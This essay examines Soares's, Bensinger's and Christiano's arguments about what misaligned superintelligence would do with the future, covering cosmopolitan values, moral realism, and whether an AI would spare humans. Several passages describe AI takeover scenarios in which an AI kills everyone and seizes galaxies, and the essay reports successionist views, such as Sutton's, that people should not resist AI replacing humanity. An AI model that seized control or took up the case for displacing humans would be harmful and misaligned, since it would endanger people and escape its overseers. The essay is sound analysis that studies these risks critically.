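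AI training rewards whatever makes the system good at its tasks. An AI has no children to raise, and it can learn to cooperate when that helps it without caring about its partners. Soares therefore gives misaligned AI a one-in-ten chance of producing a future that has plenty of conscious experience and is no worse than an empty universe, compared with about two in three for aliens.

He is rightly cautious about this gap, because nobody has met an alien, and a species descended from solitary hunters or something like ants might have little sympathy for anyone. Today's AI models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could leave an AI closer to humans than any alien is. But a system can predict what a kind person would write without being kind, much as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

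Soares expects that breeding AIs to have human values, through a process like evolution, would at best produce something like an alien, and even that is unlikely. Engineers would have to recreate the pressures that produced sympathy without knowing which ones mattered, and they would be tempted to select for useful work instead. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented contraception, which suggests that selecting minds for a goal doesn't reliably make them value it.

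### Could a superintelligence feel nothing?

Soares expects most misaligned futures to contain little or no conscious experience. To argue that powerful optimisation doesn't require consciousness, he imagines a time machine that keeps resetting the world until a chosen outcome occurs. People living through the final run would see one lucky coincidence after another, as though a brilliant planner had arranged them. But the machine only checks for the outcome and resets the world, without thinking or feeling anything.

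The obvious objection is that nobody can build such a time machine. A real superintelligence has to find its plans with limited time and energy, and may have to model itself as well as the world. Some theories hold that consciousness arises when a mind models itself, or when it makes information available to all its parts at once. If one of these theories is right, efficient minds might usually be conscious. The time machine is good evidence that optimisation can happen without consciousness, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in machines engineers could build.

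Soares is nevertheless 90% confident that fewer than 1% of random superintelligences would be conscious. That is a lot of confidence when the only clear examples of consciousness, humans and other animals, all come from one evolutionary tree. It is also barely consistent with the 10% he gives to Conscious Meh. Even if every superintelligence were conscious in the remaining 10% of cases, the chance that a random one is conscious would be at most 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. So either he thinks consciousness is nearly universal among them if it isn't very rare, or he expects some unconscious AIs to create conscious beings, perhaps in simulations.

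Whether a misaligned AI is conscious matters less to Soares's conclusion than it might seem. If a conscious AI uses galaxies for something worthless, the future moves only from Unconscious Meh to Conscious Meh. To reach Pretty Good, the AI would need to have an enormous number of good experiences.

### Outcomes in between

One commenter on the essay gave Weak Dystopia a 30% probability, arguing that an AI trained on human data might pursue distorted versions of human concerns. It might, for example, care about obedience and keep people around to obey it. Soares and Bensinger can answer that a universe of suffering people is a narrow target too. Human beings are an inefficient way to get obedience, and an AI with a distorted idea of obedience might be satisfied by trillions of tiny circuits that each output "yes".

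That answer is fair if the AI's values are far from human ones. If the AI's values are close to human ones, both horrors and good futures become more likely, as Soares accepts for aliens. Anyone Grace persuades should therefore worry more about dystopia than Soares does.

Amelia, the commenter who doubted that aliens would win, also thought Soares had neglected outcomes worth between 5% and 95% of the future's potential value. For instance, a few people might seize power and waste much of that value, but not all of it. Bensinger replied by comparing the problem to a combination lock with 1,000 digits, where the door stays shut even if someone gets 999 of them right.

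The AI's odds of opening the lock depend on how many digits there are and how it learns them. If an AI has a 99% chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it opens a 1,000-digit lock about once in 23,000 tries. At 99.9% per digit, it succeeds 37% of the time. With only ten digits, it succeeds about 90% of the time even at 99% per digit. The digits also may not be independent, because an AI that learned to care about what people want could get most of them right at once.

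Bensinger's comparison is also harsher than Yudkowsky's original claim, in which only some losses are fatal. And it doesn't fit Amelia's example very well, because people who seize power already have human brains and so start with most of the combination.

### Fragile even in human hands

But human brains may not be enough. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply a similar argument to futures in which humanity survives and stays in control. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with no war and very little animal suffering, and ask what could still be wrong with it.

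A future in which people get almost everything they want for themselves could still lose most of its potential value through any one of several mistakes. It might be far too small, since a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system of them. Its citizens might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them as software, which could be a moral catastrophe that few people notice. They might fill space with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or insist on those when only bliss matters.

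The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* represents this idea as a product of many factors. A future that scores 80% on each of ten factors achieves only about 11% of the possible value, whereas averaging the scores would give 80%. A future that scores zero on any factor has no value. Unlike with Bensinger's lock, though, a future that comes close on every factor still achieves some of the value.

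*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response, points out that if a future's value is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future would then probably matter more than surviving, even if improving it were extremely difficult. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can take it as a reason to doubt the model.

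MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it isn't intuitively obvious that a common-sense utopia achieves less than half of what is possible. On their definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a coin flip between the better future and extinction beats a guarantee of the worse one. Their view therefore implies that we should prefer a coin flip between the best possible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and many people wouldn't. If they are right, Soares's Weak Utopia could be worth much less than its name suggests, and humans without superintelligence would be giving up more.

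But a future that misses most of the possible value can still contain some. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. The future Soares expects from misaligned AI, by contrast, is barren, with no people in it and probably no experience at all.

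Humans also have an advantage over a misaligned AI because some of them may try to find out what is good and bring it about. People can hit even a tiny target if they aim at it, as the inventors of powered flight did. Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), considers whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to pursue it. If they would, even a global dictator might, under the right conditions, have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future.

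## Whether preferring human values is parochial

Soares judges every future by what humans would want on reflection, which invites the complaint that his view is parochial. He says he welcomes strange minds, yet he ranks aliens and AIs by how well they would serve values that come from human brains. A critic could compare him to someone who claims to love foreign cultures but judges each one by how closely it resembles home. Humans evolved on one planet under one set of pressures, and other minds have wants of their own, so why should human tastes decide what happens to whole galaxies?

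Soares calls his standard of good "cosmopolitan value". Under it, strange minds and ways of life are welcome, and their welfare matters as well as that of humans. He has three replies to the complaint that preferring human values is parochial.

Soares first replies that cosmopolitanism has specific content and is not an average of what every mind wants. If it were an average, a machine that wanted paperclips would make paperclips somewhat good just by existing. A cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that friendly, sentient aliens will turn a galaxy into an amazing civilisation than that a machine will fill it with paperclips. Bensinger similarly told a reader that someone who embraces every difference in values as far as possible ends up with no preferences at all.

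Soares then argues that these demands are complex, so other minds need not share them. He suggests that humans came to care about strangers because they depended on people outside their families, were too stupid to calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, and developed too fast for natural selection to remove the kindness that didn't. He doesn't know how often these conditions occur together elsewhere, and his best guess is that most aliens would not be happy to meet us.

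Finally, he says that no value system is written into the universe. Even if one were, he adds, that alone would give people no reason to adopt it, just as they would have no reason to adopt goals that a pile of sand happened to spell out in Morse code. When people call human values flawed, they are judging some of their values by others, as when compassion overrides a fear of foreigners.

### The ant-people and the Fuzzies

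Soares imagines a species of ant-people who would like to kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who refrain only because of treaties backed by force. He would be fond of them anyway. He pictures humans drawing cartoons in which the ant-people discover friendship, while the real ant-people explain that they have no such feelings. He takes this to show that cosmopolitan values are human, not universal, because we would want to treat the ant-people fairly even though they wouldn't want to treat us fairly.

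Suppose the ant-people are about to annihilate the Fuzzies, a weaker species on a planet inside ant-people territory. If a trillion ant-people want the planet cleared and a million Fuzzies want to live, averaging everyone's preferences favours the ant-people. Soares's cosmopolitan cares about the welfare of both species, whatever they think of each other, and would protect the Fuzzies. The cosmopolitan would do this by trade, because war is wasteful, but would not agree to care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with a species that has no compassion for them.

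The example works well against the idea that tolerance means neutrality, but it is an easy case, because the Fuzzies want to live and humans are not the only ones who object to the killing. The complaint has more force when there is no victim. Soares guesses that in a universe shared by humans and ant-people, the vast majority of the value would come from the humans and from contact between the two species. If humanity had three times as much territory as its neighbour, he wouldn't give up a third of its stars to make the shares equal, though he thinks humans value fairness a great deal. An ant-person philosopher might make the same argument in favour of ant-people.

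In other ways his standard is very broad. He thinks the most common kind of alien may have no conscious experience but still do things humans would rightly celebrate. He finds it plausible that people would prefer sharing the universe with such aliens to having it all to themselves.

### Whose values count

A reader on the EA Forum gave up on estimating the odds because it wasn't clear whose extrapolated values defined "value". Bensinger told the reader to use their own view of which outcomes are better or worse. He also predicted that extrapolating from his brain alone would give the same final answers as extrapolating from everyone's. He reasoned that he would probably want to take everyone else's values into account, and that satisfying his selfish wants would take almost no resources.

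That prediction may be right about Bensinger, but it is a big claim about people in general. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and shares much of MIRI's pessimism, wrote in a later discussion that he probably wouldn't endorse the conclusions many other people would reach after long reflection. He found the reasoning that leads some effective altruists to care only about pleasure and suffering "deeply horrifying". If people would reach such different conclusions after reflection, "human values" is a less definite target than Soares's ranking suggests.

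*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is more hopeful. It argues that suffering probably exists because it was useful to evolution, so an efficient system built for another purpose wouldn't contain it, and even a minuscule concern about suffering would be enough to design it out. The strongest counterargument it considers is that some people might use their share of the universe to torture their enemies forever.

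Another commenter asked why humans should hope to meet aliens when they could create better ones. Soares suspects that meeting aliens would be good, partly because they would be minds that humans had not made, even though humans would then control less of the universe. The discussion led to a comparison between a tiger and a designer housecat. A breeder can produce a cat that is safer and friendlier than a tiger, but most people would still be sorry to lose tigers, partly because nobody designed them to please us.

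That is a real consideration, but the tiger also has to be interesting in itself. Nobody would have designed a misaligned AI's goals either, and Soares doesn't think this makes its squiggles worth having.

### What a moral realist could say

Soares's claim that no standard is written into the universe is the easiest part of his argument to attack. Moral realists think some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone values, and he mostly just denies it. He argues that a value has to be in us to move us. But believing that 17 is prime also takes a brain, and whether 17 is prime doesn't depend on brains. A realist can say the same about cruelty being wrong, so this part of the argument assumes realism is false instead of showing it.

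Soares's warning holds even if he is wrong about this, however, because it requires only that a superintelligence could fail to care about the true morality, if there is one. To reject the warning, a moral realist must also claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind will both discover what is right and act on it. MIRI's founders began with an assumption like this before Yudkowsky rejected it, and one reader of Soares's 2023 follow-up still hoped that any AI able to think about such questions would settle on maximising positive experiences. Some intelligent people knowingly do wrong, which is some evidence against this claim.

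Bostrom (2024) raises a more unusual challenge in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He argues that humanity probably exists within a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful entities whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation, if we live in one. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain some of these.

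The host's members could develop norms, much as countries have. They might do so even without meeting, if each can predict how the others will act and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Bostrom thinks humans could have prudential reasons to respect such norms, because the host might affect things humans care about, and moral reasons as well. For example, a passenger strong enough to force a train window shut may still owe some deference to the others in the compartment if they all want it open. If there are moral truths to discover, he also sees no reason to expect humans, a young species with a troubled history, to be better at finding them than minds that surpass humans at almost everything else. He concludes that people should try to build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in what it demands.

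This version of the parochialism complaint is better than the appeal to averages because it gives humans reasons to listen to other minds. But Soares can reply that those reasons start from things humans already care about, such as being considerate. Nobody knows whether the norms exist, either, or what they would be.

Bostrom's view also doesn't clearly favour misaligned AI. He notes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, which makes human goals fairly easy to satisfy. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that always want more, and these want different things, the host might prefer that humans solve alignment first. But he thinks the host would probably dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. MIRI's halt carries that risk, and Bostrom considers a global moratorium riskier in this way than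 a short pause by one leading developer.

### Those who would accept a successor

In 2023 Soares returned to the subject in a short post called "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". People kept hearing him ask for an AI that shared his narrow tastes, such as a liking for vanilla ice cream, while he heard them say that AI would automatically care about all sentient beings. He shared that cosmopolitan dream, but wrote that "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars." He thought an AI would no more care about all sentient beings automatically than it would automatically like vanilla ice cream.

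In the comments he named two people he thought were making this mistake: Robin Hanson, the economist behind the "grabby aliens" argument, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward. According to one reader's summary, Hanson expects any descendants of ours who spread to the stars to be doing complex and valuable things.

Sutton has been blunter, asking in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) quote in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he said that humans had succeeded many predecessors and that it was "kind of arrogant" to think the human form should last forever. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* reports that he later said AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Larry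 Page, a co-founder of Google, has dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the danger of AI seriously, told Soares that he either misunderstood the position of people like Sutton or wasn't engaging with its important parts. As Christiano summarizes it, they can accept that AIs will want different things from humans, and that humans would do better by their own standards if they stayed in charge. But they think it would be wrong to keep AIs as slaves forever to guarantee that, because humans wouldn't want such treatment if the positions were reversed, and because people alive today have benefited from earlier generations letting values change. The paperclip example also makes an AI's goals sound sterile, when its real goals might be as rich and odd as anything evolution produced.

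When Christiano asked Sutton about this, Sutton agreed that, all else being equal, it would be better to hand the future to human minds running on computers than to powerful AIs, but he thought the alignment researchers' alternative was a slave society. Soares replied that Christiano's summary was probably better than his own would have been, and that it included the argument about reversed positions, which he had missed.

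The worry about slavery is a good reason not to enslave AIs, but it isn't a reason to hurry to build them, because people who don't build an AI aren't mistreating it. Reversing the positions doesn't obviously justify a successor killing its makers either, since few people would accept a rule that let their own children kill them. To conclude "don't resist" from these arguments, Sutton would need to think that a long delay is itself very bad or that the succession would probably be peaceful. His question about AIs killing everyone suggests that he isn't relying on a peaceful one.

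By 2026 the view was known as AI successionism and had an organised following. In Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel described an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

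Faggella's requirement that a successor be *worthy* is much stricter than accepting any successor. Soares also hopes for descendants much greater than present-day humans, so the two could agree on a great deal. But they would need to be able to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one before it took over, and Soares complains that nobody can.

Some critics have tried to explain successionism's appeal psychologically. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the view helps people building a dangerous technology feel better about their work, and that it is assembled from older ideas that make humanity's replacement seem less tragic. In a podcast for Vox, Samuel traced it to religious ideas of salvation. Either account might explain why successionism spreads, but neither shows that it is false. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* thought it illegitimate to rule out every form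 of succession now, and Soares would presumably agree.

### A trillionth part of kindness

Christiano agreed with the 2023 post that an AI wouldn't develop cosmopolitan values automatically. His main objection was to a narrower claim he thought Soares was also implying, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them as raw material.

He meant a very slight regard for the wishes of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. Humans have some of this regard for animals, and he guessed that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to it. An AI might need to devote only a trillionth. If it controlled a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of the stars would be 100 million.

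One commenter estimated that sparing Earth would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, and Christiano thought this roughly right. If the AI's resources last ten billion years and it has no preference for using them sooner, a month is about eight trillionths of the total. This fits Christiano's remark that an AI devoting a trillionth of its resources to humans might store people's minds and revive them later, whereas at a billionth he didn't think anyone would have to die.

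One reason to expect even a trillionth is that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, have at least that much kindness. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain this, including trading favours and using empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought the list counted against Yudkowsky, because if ten separate things each push a species towards kindness, other minds will probably have some of them or something similar, and the differences will tend to average out. AI might also become kind because it learns by imitating humans and its developers reward it for appearing kind. Christiano did find one counterargument compelling, which was that evolution stopped shaping humans at about the point they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. That training could remove any kindness that reduced the AI's performance.

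Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. An AI that cared slightly about people might kill them anyway while fighting for control, or because it wanted something incompatible with their survival.

Soares conceded that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's preferences in precisely the right way might give them an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it in that way. It might instead grant wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive. It is also unclear whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans have the kind of regard for others' preferences that Christiano described. If he could satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, he would rather spend the money on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood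 friendship.

Conitzer describes a related difficulty in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He argues that people, as the weaker party, would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary decency sound far harder than it is. He argued that a decent person tries something else if the other party hates their help, and that they can see humans don't want to be killed without a complete theory of what humans would want on reflection. Another commenter added that a helper afraid of doing harm could leave the weaker species alone.

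This side of the argument seems stronger to me on the question of killing, because "don't kill them" is a much easier target than "give them the future they would ideally choose". Soares moved a little in the same direction, saying the conversation had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans around and warp them into something it preferred. He wasn't sure he would go above 90% confidence in the bleaker view.

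Habryka doubted that even real kindness would last, because a mind that becomes vastly more intelligent will revise its concepts. It might discard the idea of "the preferences of existing weak agents", much as people stopped honouring the gods, not out of cruelty but because they no longer believed in them. An AI might conclude that the kind thing is to create better beings rather than favour those who happen to be alive already.

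Christiano answered that this was really a prediction about what humans would do after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would discard 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Someone else argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development to preserve that kindness. Habryka replied that the result would look fine to the AI but could still horrify him. Habryka's view gets some support from a reader who loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without them.

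Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of other human-like preferences, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or having power over others. From a selfish point of view, Dai might prefer an AI that killed everyone. Dai also worried that readers would take Christiano's 50% to mean an even chance of death or a small utopia, and find that gamble attractive compared with a long halt and dying of old age.

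Christiano said he had never claimed the surviving half would be pleasant. But he thought training gave AI much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans, because it would gain nothing from spite. Dai suggested spite might come from training AIs to compete with one another, or from clumsy attempts to teach them justice.

None of this changes Soares's odds for misaligned AI much. An AI that gives humanity a trillionth of the universe and wastes the rest still produces a "Meh" future on his scale, even if everyone alive is delighted. The dispute matters far more to people who mainly want to know whether they and their families will survive. A later thread, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, opened by describing the matter as unresolved. One person answered that Christiano had overrated human kindness, since humanity produced both Gandhi and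 Hitler and millions of ordinary people went along with each.

### The 2025 restatement

In the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the argument as a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". Most possible minds do not value variety, so anyone who does can't hand the future to the first superintelligence anyone builds. It would probably use its head start to prevent any other civilisation from existing in its part of the universe.

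They illustrate this with a parable from Soares's 2023 post. Some engineers reassure themselves that their AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI then kills everyone, burns the young civilisations it finds around other stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches, though they are extremely complex and no two lines are alike.

Christiano said in 2023 that the parable is persuasive because the AI's goals sound silly and because of the killing along the way. He has a point about the goals, since readers might feel differently if the puppets were doing mathematics. The killing is harder to set aside, because Sutton's question included it and Yudkowsky and Soares now call it a grotesque tragedy whatever comes afterwards.

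They also don't want humans to rule forever by this century's standards, and they call a future locked into today's values "outright dystopian". Long after a halt, they might even welcome minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, as long as there were guardrails. Humans or their descendants would presumably decide where those go, so a critic can still object that humans have kept the final say. They answer that if humans give it up now, it will go to whichever machine is finished first, which would leave the ant-people and the Fuzzies without a say too.
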